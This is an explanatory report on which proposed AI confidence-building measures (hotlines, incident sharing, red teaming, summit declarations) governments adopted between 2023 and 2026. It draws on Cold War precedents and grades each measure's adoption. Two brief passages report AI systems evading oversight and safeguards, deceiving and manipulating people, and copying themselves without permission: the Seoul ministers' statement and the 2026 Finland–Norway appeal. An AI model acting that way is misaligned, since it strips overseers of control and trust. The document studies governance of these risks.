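# Which proposed confidence-building measures for AI governments adopted, 2023–2026

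## What confidence-building measures are and why they were proposed for AI

A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that a state takes to lower the risk that another state will misread its actions or intentions. For example, an army may tell its neighbours about a large exercise before the troops move, or two navies may agree on signals for ships that meet at sea. The term entered diplomatic language in the 1970s, after the United States and the Soviet Union had tried several such steps, starting with a hotline between their leaders in 1963. From about 2020, researchers, AI companies and UN bodies proposed similar steps for artificial intelligence. They feared that states would misjudge one another's AI systems, or that a state would mistake an unintended action by a rival's system for an attack.

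The usual definition of confidence-building measures (CBMs) comes from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which keeps a repository of them from all regions of the world. Its *Military CBMs* defines them as "planned procedures to prevent hostilities, to avert escalation, to reduce military tension" and to build trust between countries. Governments can take these measures alone or with others, before, during or after a conflict. The measures don't require equal forces or a shared view of the threat, but they do require a shared wish to avoid escalation. UNODA also sees no correlation between the number of measures a state takes part in and its security, so a long list of adopted measures is little evidence by itself that a state is secure.

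A government that breaks a voluntary promise can still face political consequences. Puscas's study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, draws on colleagues who work on nuclear, biological, space and cyber matters. They had seen stern political reactions when a state abruptly dropped a practice it had followed for decades. They had also seen states gradually neglect their promises. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, have agreed to report on their laboratories and on disease outbreaks, but their reports have been scant and inconsistent, partly because they lack trained staff but mainly because they are unwilling to report.

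### Arms control, verification and domestic law

*AI and International Stability*, a 2021 paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, uses "arms control" to mean agreements to forgo developing, fielding or using certain weapons, or certain features or applications of them. Confidence-building measures work mostly through transparency, notification and monitoring. For example, a state can announce a military exercise without giving up any weapons. The two categories overlap somewhat, since the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' repository of confidence-building measures also includes restrictions on troop movements and even on the number of weapons in use.

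In arms control, verification means checking whether a party keeps to a limit. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, look for things the treaty forbids. Confidence-building can also involve observers and inspectors, whose job is usually to check whether a state's statements about its own activities are true.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), which has the same title as Puscas's study, is the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. It distinguishes domestic regulation, which sets rules between companies and consumers, from confidence-building measures, which make states more predictable to each other. Watermarking can serve both purposes. A law that makes companies watermark AI-generated images protects the public at home. Watermarking can also build confidence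 abroad if, for example, a government commits to marking its own AI-generated material so that other governments can trace it in a crisis.

### The four categories

Shoker and colleagues sorted their proposals into four categories, based loosely on the five used by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA): communication and coordination, observation and verification, military constraints, training and education, and cooperation and integration. They kept three of these, dropped constraints and training, and added transparency, much of which UNODA includes under communication.

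| Category | What it does | Military example | AI example from the 2023 workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication and coordination | Lets governments ask and answer before a misunderstanding grows | A direct line between defence ministers | Telling other parties about a dangerous failure of a model |
| Observation and verification | Lets outsiders look for themselves | Surveillance flights over each other's territory | No separate measure, only a discussion of inspections and chip controls |
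| Cooperation and integration | Puts the parties to work on a common problem | Joint search-and-rescue missions | Joint red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses |
| Transparency | Tells others what they would otherwise have to guess | Exchange of figures on military budgets | System cards, which describe a model's uses, limits and test results |

Shoker and colleagues concede that many measures fit more than one category. The lack of a category for constraints matters more. Nothing on the workshop's list involves a state agreeing to refrain from anything, and a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, for instance, has no obvious place in the scheme. The omission was somewhat realistic, since Puscas notes that states in multilateral talks have promoted constraints less often than transparency or cooperation.

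### Two Cold War cases

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped into each other, and aircraft of both sides made threatening passes. A captain had to guess whether such an encounter was bad seamanship, harassment or the start of an attack. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs then finished the agreement in only two nine-day sessions, away from political attention.

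According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 required ships manoeuvring near one another to use accepted international signals and barred each side from simulating attacks on the other's vessels. Each side would warn ships when its submarines were exercising near them and would normally give three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger navigation or flight. The two sides reported incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals and met every year to review the agreement. Without giving up any ships, each navy could learn what the other was about to do and, after a collision, get the other side's account through a naval channel.

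The evidence that this worked is mostly testimony. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. He had an interest in saying so and did not publish a count, but relations between the two countries were poor at the time, when one would have expected more trouble at sea. Other governments evidently saw some use in the idea. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed such agreements with Moscow.

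Advance notice of exercises addressed a worse fear, that a large manoeuvre might be cover for a surprise attack. In the CSCE's *Helsinki Final Act* (1975), 35 states agreed to announce exercises of 25,000 or more troops at least 21 days ahead. An American briefing paper in the Ford Library called the measure "modest but significant" and credited the smaller European countries with pressing for it. A general staff could then compare the troops it saw with the exercise its neighbour had announced. A match was somewhat reassuring, and the lack of any announcement was also useful information.

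The early record was thin. Wolfgang Richter, a retired colonel who had advised Germany's mission to the OSCE, the body that grew out of the Helsinki conference, counts 72 large manoeuvres that states notified between 1975 and 1986. Foreign observers attended 47 of them, under narrow restrictions. Only in 1986, with Mikhail Gorbachev changing Soviet policy, did the same states agree on something firmer at Stockholm:

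- The notice period doubled to 42 days, and the threshold fell to 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks.
- States had to invite observers once an exercise reached 17,000 troops.
- A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection, with its team on the ground within 36 hours. No state had to accept more than three a year.

Observers first went out under these rules in 1987 and could confirm that states were complying. A weak voluntary measure had become a strong one, but only after eleven years and a change of Soviet leadership. That history is relevant when judging AI measures that are about three years old.

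Confidence-building measures also do not stop countries that are determined to fight. India and China had several such measures for their disputed border and still fought there in 2020. But CNAS argues that the agreements probably kept the death toll down, because both sides generally avoided using firearms, as they had promised in 1996 and 2005.

### Why AI seemed to need them

*The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney, was an early proposal to apply confidence-building measures, a Cold War tool, to AI. This line of work starts from the premise that AI systems fail in ways that are hard to foresee. A system that does well in the laboratory can break down when conditions change, and militaries have little data on the events they care about most. For example, no large set of real nuclear attacks exists on which to train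 an early-warning algorithm. Rivalry makes this worse, because a military that believes its competitor is about to field a system has a reason to cut its own testing short. Developers of foundation models, which are trained on vast amounts of data and can then be adapted to many tasks, face a further difficulty because they often discover what the models can do only by testing them after training.

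An accident becomes an international problem when it escalates. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of the order "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". A human officer can use judgment in carrying it out, but an autonomous vessel follows its programming even in situations nobody foresaw when writing it. Two such systems from rival states can also trigger responses from each other, much as trading algorithms have done in financial markets. And a government that agrees to a ceasefire cannot recall a drone that has lost its radio link. Horowitz and Scharre admit that slow communications have caused the same problem with human troops, as when the Battle of New Orleans took place after a peace treaty had ended the War of 1812.

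Autonomous systems can also make it unclear who, or what, was responsible for an attack. If one fires on a country's soldiers, that country may have only minutes to decide whether the attack was a deliberate signal or a malfunction. Shoker and colleagues illustrate the problem with Iran Air Flight 655, which the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, killing 290 civilians. By their account, the ship's Aegis system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later identified it correctly, but the crew kept to the first identification. The commander of a nearby ship had worked out that the plane was civilian but said nothing because he trusted Aegis more than his own judgement. Although this happened long before modern AI, an outside government would have had much the same difficulty dividing blame between the machine, the captain and the US government. A more recent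 case is the Kargu-2 drone in Libya, which a 2021 UN report described as a lethal autonomous weapon in use, though specialists disputed that description.

Not everyone accepts that AI makes war by mistake more likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* sets out the counter-argument for nuclear weapons, which is that militaries want systems that work and test them, and that leaders want to keep their options open in a crisis, so they have a strong reason not to hand a launch decision to software. The article's own position is that both views may be right at different times, depending on how far people over-trust a new system and how sure a state is that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. It also concedes that there is too little evidence to settle the question empirically. The 2023 workshop reasoned from older technologies because it considered the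 risks from foundation models "currently nascent or empirically unconfirmed". The case for these measures therefore rested on plausible mechanisms and on accidents with other machines. That may be enough to justify a precaution that takes little effort, but it is a weaker basis than the Soviet and American navies had in 1968, after real collisions.

Confidence-building measures appealed in large part because they are easier to set up than a treaty. A treaty needs many parties and agreement on what it covers, which is hard to settle for a general-purpose technology like AI. The UN talks on conventional weapons cover only things that count as weapons, so they leave out a text generator that distorts an intelligence summary. A few governments can agree on a voluntary measure, try it, and change or drop it as the technology changes. Shoker and colleagues add that safety research can be partly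 separated from performance research, so rivals can share methods for testing a model without showing each other how to build a stronger one.

States disagree, however, about what the measures are for. Puscas found that in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, several states insisted that confidence-building must not replace binding law, while others treated it as a goal in itself. A government may therefore support such measures because it would rather not sign anything stronger. Sources also differ on how much the parties must agree on beforehand. UNODA holds that they need not share an assessment of the situation, whereas the 2023 proceedings suggest that a hotline for AI may work only between states with common values about the risks. If that is right, the measures are hardest to establish between the rivals that most need them.

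### Companies, institutes and summits

Cold War confidence-building measures concerned ships and troops that belonged to governments. Companies build most foundation models, and officials may not know what a model in their own country can do, which makes it hard to reassure foreign counterparts about it. Shoker and colleagues therefore wrote their proposals for AI companies as well as states. Their co-authors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Companies already used some of the proposed measures, such as system cards, and can do so without any government adopting them.

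Governments worry most about frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is far from one now.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States set up the first ones around the end of 2023 and have since renamed them the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, respectively.

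Governments use the AI summits to discuss advanced AI with one another and with the companies that build it. The series began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. A separate series on military AI, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), began in The Hague in February 2023.

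## The list of proposals and a test of adoption

Three published lists contain most of the proposed confidence-building measures for AI. Horowitz and Scharre wrote theirs for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in 2021, Shoker and colleagues published the results of the OpenAI–Berkeley workshop in August 2023, and Puscas compiled a list for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in 2024. The lists overlap less than one might expect. The CNAS paper is mostly about drones and nuclear forces, the workshop's list is about foundation models and the companies that build them, and UNIDIR focused on what a broad group of states would be willing to discuss.

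### What the catalogs proposed

The CNAS paper grew out of workshops in Washington, Oxford and Stanford in 2019 and 2020. Horowitz and Scharre begin with broad steps: states would publish principles for the responsible use of military AI, encourage their academics to meet, open direct talks between armed forces and perhaps agree on a code of conduct. To address the unreliability of AI systems, governments would stress the importance of testing, explain how their militaries test AI, work towards common standards and promote shared civilian research on safety. States would also promise that a human will make every decision to launch nuclear weapons, and they would give up uncrewed bombers and submarines that carry nuclear arms. As far as Horowitz and Scharre knew, no state had deployed such vehicles.

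Their most detailed proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would agree on how uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave when they meet, tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, and settle questions through military channels. They suggest a hotline only as an optional part of this agreement. Such rules would be fairly easy to check because anyone nearby can see what a drone does, even without access to its code.

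A government could also act alone by announcing that its autonomous ships will fire only if fired on first. If every navy did the same and kept to it, no autonomous ship would start a fight. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that states abandon such rules when following them becomes too dangerous. In the First World War, submarines couldn't follow the old rules for stopping merchant ships without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. Horowitz and Scharre are also cautious about two smaller ideas, marking autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals and keeping them out of certain areas. A state could use false markings, and the places where an exclusion zone would help most are often disputed borders.

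UNIDIR took up the subject in December 2022 with Puscas's framing paper, which is more a project plan than a catalog. Puscas suggests limits on AI in nuclear operations and repeats the proposal for an autonomous incidents agreement, but cites Horowitz and Scharre for both, so the paper doesn't count as independent support for either idea. The project then produced a survey of risks, *AI and International Security* (2023), before turning to specific measures.

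The 2023 workshop had seven proposals, or six in the abstract, which puts red teaming and table-top exercises together. Shoker and colleagues describe them as follows:

- **Crisis hotlines** would let a government ask who or what was responsible for an escalation, and explain its red lines before anyone crosses them.
- **Incident sharing** could take the form of a database of security incidents that foundation models have caused. Participants did not settle what counts as an incident or why anyone would report one.
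- **Model, transparency and system cards** would, for military systems, also describe how operators may come to rely on them too much. Outsiders would struggle to verify the cards, and an adversary might exaggerate or understate what its model can do.
- **Content provenance and watermarks** would help governments identify AI-generated material. Provenance methods attach a record of origin and edits to a file, while watermarks hide a signal in the content. Some image watermarks don't survive JPEG compression.
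- **Joint red teaming** would show officials what a model can do. It needs little background in machine learning, so people from outside the field can take part.
- **Table-top exercises** would have officials talk through an imagined crisis. NATO's cyber defence centre could add foundation models to Locked Shields, an exercise that drew more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022.
- **Dataset and evaluation sharing** would let companies exchange examples of requests that a model ought to refuse, such as requests for help with chemical weapons. American arms-export rules restrict some of this information, so many companies test only with material that the rules don't cover.

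The proceedings also have a section on policies and procedures, which neither version of the list includes. For example, a government could publish how it approves AI systems for its forces. If that reveals too much, it could name only the officials who approve them.

Puscas proposed ten measures, most with more than one option for carrying them out. She tested them on delegates from a select group of states at the end of May 2024. The delegates scored each option from 1 to 4, once for political acceptability and once for likely impact.

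| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for high-risk uses, for instance in a joint declaration | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Write a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Start a new international mechanism on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
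| Create a UN expert group on confidence-building for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The option rated most acceptable was one a government can carry out at home without promising anything to a rival. Joint principles scored highest for impact but lower for acceptability, and Puscas suspects that the commitment they imply put some delegates off. She calls the scores illustrative, and gaps of a tenth or two mean little. The scores are still useful as a prediction that governments would take up talks and the exchange of good practice before new institutions.

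More recent proposals tend to concern only the United States and China. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2025) recommends including more scientists in unofficial and semi-official dialogues, and suggests Britain and Japan as partners if work with China proves impossible. Brookings' *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks* proposes that technical experts from government agencies meet often and exchange research on model risks, without bargaining. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) favours limited sharing of information about new threats and methods for detecting dangerous capabilities.

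In China, CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University, would begin with misuse by non-state actors and include measures to reduce AI-enabled cyber incidents. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* forecasts a process of at least one to two years that might link expert bodies able to evaluate models and add narrow measures on cyber and biological misuse. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* covers a single measure, a warning line. All of these develop ideas already in the older catalogs but are more specific about which offices should talk and what they should discuss first.

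### The thirteen measures

The proposals reduce to thirteen measures that one can check against what governments have done.

| Measure | What governments would do | Where it was proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-risk statements | Say together that advanced AI carries certain dangers | No catalog in this form; Puscas (2024) comes closest, with joint declarations on high-risk uses |
| Regular government talks | Meet on a schedule to discuss AI risks | Horowitz and Scharre, for armed forces; Puscas (2024) |
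| Crisis hotline | Keep a direct line open for emergencies | Shoker and colleagues; Horowitz and Scharre, as an option |
| Incident sharing | Tell others about AI failures and serious misuse | Shoker and colleagues; Puscas (2024), as an example |
| Human control of nuclear decisions | Promise that no machine will decide on a launch | Horowitz and Scharre; Puscas (2022), as limits on AI in nuclear operations |
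| Norms for military AI | Agree on principles for developing and using it | Horowitz and Scharre; Puscas (2024) |
| Sharing of evaluations and datasets | Exchange tests, test methods and safety data | Shoker and colleagues; the two other catalogs have versions limited to testing methods and practices |
| Joint red teaming | Attack a model together to find its weaknesses | Shoker and colleagues |
| Table-top exercises | Rehearse an AI crisis around a table | Shoker and colleagues; Puscas (2024), as a format for later talks |
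| Model and system cards | Publish a model's uses, limits and test results | Shoker and colleagues |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Make AI-generated material traceable | Shoker and colleagues |
| Observation and verification | Let others check whether a statement is true | Shoker and colleagues, as a topic without a listed measure |
| Rules for encounters between autonomous systems | Agree on how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave when they meet | Horowitz and Scharre; Puscas (2022); Puscas (2024), within a code of conduct |

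No catalog includes shared-risk statements, which is a little odd. The omission may reflect a view that agreement about the dangers comes before confidence-building, and delegates at the UNIDIR workshop did say that dialogue could begin with a conversation about risks. The list here includes these statements because leaving them out would hide some of what governments have done.

Some proposals fit inside a broader item. Markings and exclusion zones fall under the rules for encounters, the ban on uncrewed nuclear bombers falls under human control of nuclear decisions, and legal reviews of new weapons fall under military norms. A UN expert group would be one form of regular talks.

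The list deliberately excludes two popular ideas, Track II dialogues and national AI strategies. Track II dialogues are meetings between academics, which can help governments, but the participants aren't officials and can't make commitments for their governments. National AI strategies are harder to exclude, because Puscas's framing paper treats national doctrines for AI as an early confidence-building measure, on the grounds that they signal an intention to build safe systems. But governments write strategies for many reasons, including economic ones, and if every strategy counted, a state could be an adopter without ever having addressed another state.

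### Five grades of adoption

Adoption needs to be graded, because a yes-or-no answer would treat a sentence in a communiqué the same as a hotline that officers have used in an emergency. Cyber researchers have faced the same problem. *Cyber Confidence Building Measures*, published by interface, maps how states carry out the measures they have agreed on in the OSCE, the UN and several other bodies, and separates measures that states actively apply from those that rely on implicit actions. For AI, where most measures are newer, it is more useful to grade how far each one has got.

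| Grade | What has happened | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Not taken up | No government has formally raised the measure with another | A search of official texts that finds nothing |
| Discussed | Officials have raised it with another government | An agenda, a working paper or a readout, meaning a government's own summary of a meeting |
| Stated | One or more governments have publicly committed to it | A dated text and the names of the states behind it |
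| Set up | Something exists that can do the job | A working procedure, responsible offices, and a first test, meeting or exchange |
| Used | The measure has done its job at least once | A dated case, preferably one that both sides or an independent record confirm |

The most common mistake is to count an announcement as a working mechanism. Ministers can sign an agreement to open a channel before anyone has chosen the equipment, decided who will answer or written down what the channel is for. The measure is only "stated" until all three are done. A promise to hold annual talks is likewise "stated" until the first meeting. If the meetings later stop, the grade should include the date they stopped and can be lowered.

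Each government writes its own readout of a meeting for its own public, and one may report an agreement where the other mentions only a topic that came up. A single readout is good evidence that a government wants to be seen discussing something, but it can't show that the other government has committed itself. A joint measure therefore counts as "stated" only if there is a common text or two accounts that match on the point. For a promise about a government's own conduct, that government's statement is enough.

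A measure also does not count as "used" if someone only tried to use it. In February 2023, during the crisis over a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, called his Chinese counterparts on an existing hotline. The People's Liberation Army refused to take the call, so the hotline was in place but failed to serve its purpose that month. Shoker and colleagues report several explanations from researchers, including that the Chinese military saw such measures as a disadvantage and that its officers avoid bringing bad news to political leaders.

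A high grade doesn't prove that a measure works well. The United States and China signed agreements on military encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, yet Horowitz and Scharre note that incidents continued. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Puscas, a state may declare no major changes despite large advances in its biotechnology industry, or submit wrong figures because its agencies failed to coordinate. Those reports would earn the grade "used", though a reader might learn little from them.

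The grades fit some measures better than others. A shared-risk statement has most of its effect on the day governments publish it, so "stated" is close to the best grade it can get, whereas a hotline that never gets past "stated" has achieved very little. A promise about nuclear launches would count as "set up" if a government turned it into orders or law. Showing that it was "used" would require a decision in which the rule made a difference, and outsiders would rarely learn of one.

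A company's system card counts as a government measure only when a government requires the card, writes one for its own system or arranges to exchange such cards. A domestic law on watermarks builds confidence only to the extent that other governments can rely on it to judge what they are seeing.

"Not taken up" is the least certain grade. It means that there is no public sign of adoption. Armed forces and intelligence services talk to each other in private, and they may have discussed some of these measures that way. The lack of a public sign is still informative for measures like system cards or common norms, which have to be public to work, but much less so for a military channel.

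### Rivals and allies

Who adopted a measure matters as well as its grade. Delegates at the 2024 UNIDIR workshop pointed out that, historically, it was commonly adversaries who agreed on confidence-building measures. Two allies that share intelligence and train together already have many ways to clear up a misunderstanding. Testing AI models together may make them better at testing, but it does little to reduce the danger that a rival will mistake an accident for an attack.

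Still, Horowitz and Scharre see some value in principles that only like-minded states accept, because these can make conduct more transparent and give other states something to join later. Puscas reports that participants in her workshop warned that small groups would develop local standards that are "impossible" to spread more widely afterwards. Each view could be right about different measures. A state that joins late can easily endorse a text on military norms, but a testing network may depend on secrets that its members won't share with a rival.

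For large international declarations, it is useful to check whether states that might fight each other, such as the United States and China, the United States and Russia, or India and Pakistan, have accepted the same commitment. A declaration supported only by the United States and China may do more to prevent a war than one with sixty supporters.

### Did a catalog lead to it?

Governments often do things that resemble a proposal on one of these lists, but the resemblance doesn't show that the list influenced them, because the ideas were rarely new. Authors and their funders may be tempted to see influence anyway. Horowitz and Scharre recommended in January 2021 that states publish principles for military AI, and their leading example was the set of principles that the US Defense Department had adopted a year earlier. They also cite Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, who had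 argued in February 2020 for US–China measures on military AI and had used the Incidents at Sea Agreement as his example. If the two countries ever sign such an agreement for drones, the idea could be credited to Zhou as much as to Horowitz and Scharre.

The government's plan for red teaming also predated the workshop's proceedings. In May 2023 the Biden administration announced that several companies would open their models to a public evaluation at DEF CON, a hacking conference. The proceedings, published in August, called for collaborative red teaming, and Shoker and colleagues describe the match with the government's plan as coincidental. The proceedings also mention companies' earlier promises to the White House on watermarking.

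Publication dates don't fully settle the question. People from government attended the 2023 workshop and could have taken an idea back to their offices months before the proceedings appeared. People may also move between think tanks and ministries. Scharre, for example, led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons before he wrote about confidence-building at CNAS. In such a case it is hard to tell whether the catalog influenced policy or the reverse.

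Good evidence of influence would be an official document that cites the catalog, a negotiator who says where the idea came from, or a feature so specific that two groups are unlikely to have invented it separately. Without such evidence, influence is only possible when a catalog came first and proposed something similar. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* was online by July 2026, before the two governments announced an incident channel in September, so its influence may count as possible. The Carnegie Endowment's proposal for information-sharing already refers to an upcoming dialogue between the governments, so it may have shaped the agenda but can't have been the reason for the talks.

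### A worked example: the Washington–Moscow hotline

The hotline between Washington and Moscow passed through all five grades in about seven years, and its history shows why the dates matter.

In 1960, the idea of a direct line between the two governments was not taken up. Several people outside the top of government had suggested it, including Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, who campaigned for it in public. Neither man could commit a government, and the two governments had not yet begun formal talks on it.

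In 1962, American and Soviet negotiators **discussed** better communications at the disarmament conference in Geneva. During the Cuban missile crisis that October, messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive, and the Soviet government read one of its most important replies over the radio to save time. The United States made a detailed proposal for a direct link that December.

From April to August 1963, the hotline counts as "stated" under the test above. The Soviet delegation said in April that its government was ready to accept a direct link, and on 20 June the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum in Geneva, which Puscas describes as their first bilateral agreement. The signing made the commitment firmer but didn't change the grade, because nobody could yet send a message on the line.

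The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened on 30 August 1963. It carried written messages, not voice calls, over a wire telegraph circuit and a radiotelegraph circuit. Operators on both sides sent regular test messages, which showed that the equipment worked and that someone was at the other end, but not that a leader would use the line in an emergency.

On 5 June 1967, the first day of the Six-Day War, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent President Lyndon Johnson a message over the hotline, and Johnson replied. This is usually considered the hotline's first use in a crisis. The two governments used it again during the Arab–Israeli war of 1973.

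For almost four years, then, the hotline was only "set up". An assessment in 1965 could have called it expensive and unnecessary, but that would have been unfair, because the value of a crisis line can only be judged in a crisis. For the same reason, it would be unfair to dismiss an AI channel that governments have opened recently because it hasn't been needed yet. This allowance doesn't cover channels that they have announced but not opened, since the hotline was working only ten weeks after the agreement was signed.

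The hotline does as well as any measure could on who adopted it, since the two parties were each other's main enemy. It is harder to tell how much the early proposals contributed. Schelling and Gorkin were both early advocates, and their arguments may have made the idea familiar to officials, but two years of advocacy had not produced a line before October 1962. The line was running within a year of the missile crisis. The crisis explains that timing much better than the advocacy does, so the influence of the early proposals counts as "possible".

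## Joint statements that advanced AI is dangerous

Of the thirteen measures, joint statements that advanced AI is dangerous have collected the most signatures. The AI summits produced five main texts between November 2023 and February 2026, and the number of countries endorsing a text grew from 28 to 89. Over the same period, references to the dangers gradually disappeared from the texts. The first has a passage on catastrophic harm, while the latest doesn't contain the word "risk".

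### Five texts from four summits

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) ends with a list of the countries represented, but their governments didn't literally sign it. "Signatory" is a loose word for all of these texts. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) contains the leaders' declaration, its annex and the ministers' statement. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris statement with its signatories, and *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) contains the New Delhi text.

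| Text | Who joined | US | China | UK | Dangers named | What they promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control, with most concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation | Identify shared risks, build national policies around them, support a research network, meet again in 2024 |
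| Seoul, leaders, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | A "broad range of risks", without detail | Support AI safety institutes and build links between them |
| Seoul, ministers, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Identify thresholds for severe risk, aiming for proposals before Paris; share test data |
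| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; more joined later | No | Yes | No | Risks to the integrity of information | Study AI's effects on energy and jobs, start a UN panel and a UN dialogue |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Nothing specific; the text lists voluntary initiatives |

The number of signatories for the last two summits depends on the date of the count. For Paris, HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a later total of 64. For New Delhi, Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two organisations when the text came out. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported a total of 91 after Bangladesh,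 Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. The embassy's copy lists Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala.

All of this concerns civilian AI. The Paris statement covers only civil uses, as did the earlier summits, according to a note in the version in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025). That is a serious limit for a confidence-building measure, since much of the original worry was about drones and warning systems. Governments addressed military AI separately, in the REAIM summits and in other UN resolutions.

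### How the wording on severe risk changed

At Bletchley the governments wrote that the most capable models had potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They thought someone could misuse a model on purpose, or people could lose control of one that doesn't do what they intended. They added that nobody fully understood what these models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict. In the *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the British hosts called the declaration a landmark agreement. They had an interest in saying so, but the United States and China did both endorse the warning about catastrophic harm.

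The Seoul ministers went further than Bletchley by describing what a severe risk would be, although they replaced "catastrophic" with the milder word "severe". They wrote that a model could give real help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, or could get around its safeguards, manipulate and deceive people, or copy and adapt itself without permission. A laboratory can test for some of these things, which it can't do for "catastrophic harm". The leaders' declaration of the day before has no such passage and is mostly about institutions and cooperation.

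Most of the Bletchley governments also joined the ministers' statement, as did Mexico and New Zealand, which had not joined the Bletchley declaration. Brazil, China and Ireland joined at Bletchley but not this time. China therefore has not joined the summit statement that describes the dangers most precisely.

In Paris the signatories praised the work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, then turned to subjects such as open models, energy use, jobs and the gap between rich and poor countries. Their statement uses the word "risks" once, in a promise to keep addressing AI's risks to the integrity of information. It doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control. Britain, which had started the summit series, did not sign, and neither did the United States. According to HCAMag, a British government spokesperson said the text wasn't practical enough and had little on global governance.

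One sentence in the New Delhi declaration appears to be adapted from the Bletchley declaration. In 2023 the governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was especially urgent. In 2026 they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", replacing "risks" with "aspects" and dropping the urgency. The endorsing countries also recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". For most of the initiatives they listed, they used the phrase "take note", which in UN usage means neither approval nor disapproval. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as strong on investment and weaker on binding commitments.

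With only four summits, it is unclear whether texts lose content because more countries join. The numbers fit that explanation, but France and India each had their own agenda as hosts, and the US government changed in January 2025. China's role is also less clear than its absence from Seoul suggests. The chair's statement from China's own AI conference in July 2026, reproduced in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), includes a warning that frontier AI could threaten power grids, banks, telecommunications and transport, and a demand that AI stay under human control. A chair's statement doesn't commit the other participants, but this one shows that the Chinese hosts were willing to put such dangers in writing.

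A smaller group of countries returned to the stronger language in September 2026. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched an appeal to keep the most advanced models under human control, and the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards. At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). A day later, The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) reported that 21 countries had joined, but not the United States or China.

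### The UN resolutions and the scientific reports

The UN General Assembly passed two general resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States led the first, in March, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. China led the second, in July, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. The Assembly adopted both without a vote, and each power supported the other's text. The Seoul leaders said the American resolution "solidified the global understanding on the need for safeguards". Both resolutions exclude military AI and are mainly about development. They are evidence that Washington and Beijing could agree on AI in general terms, but they add little to the Bletchley Declaration's description of the dangers.

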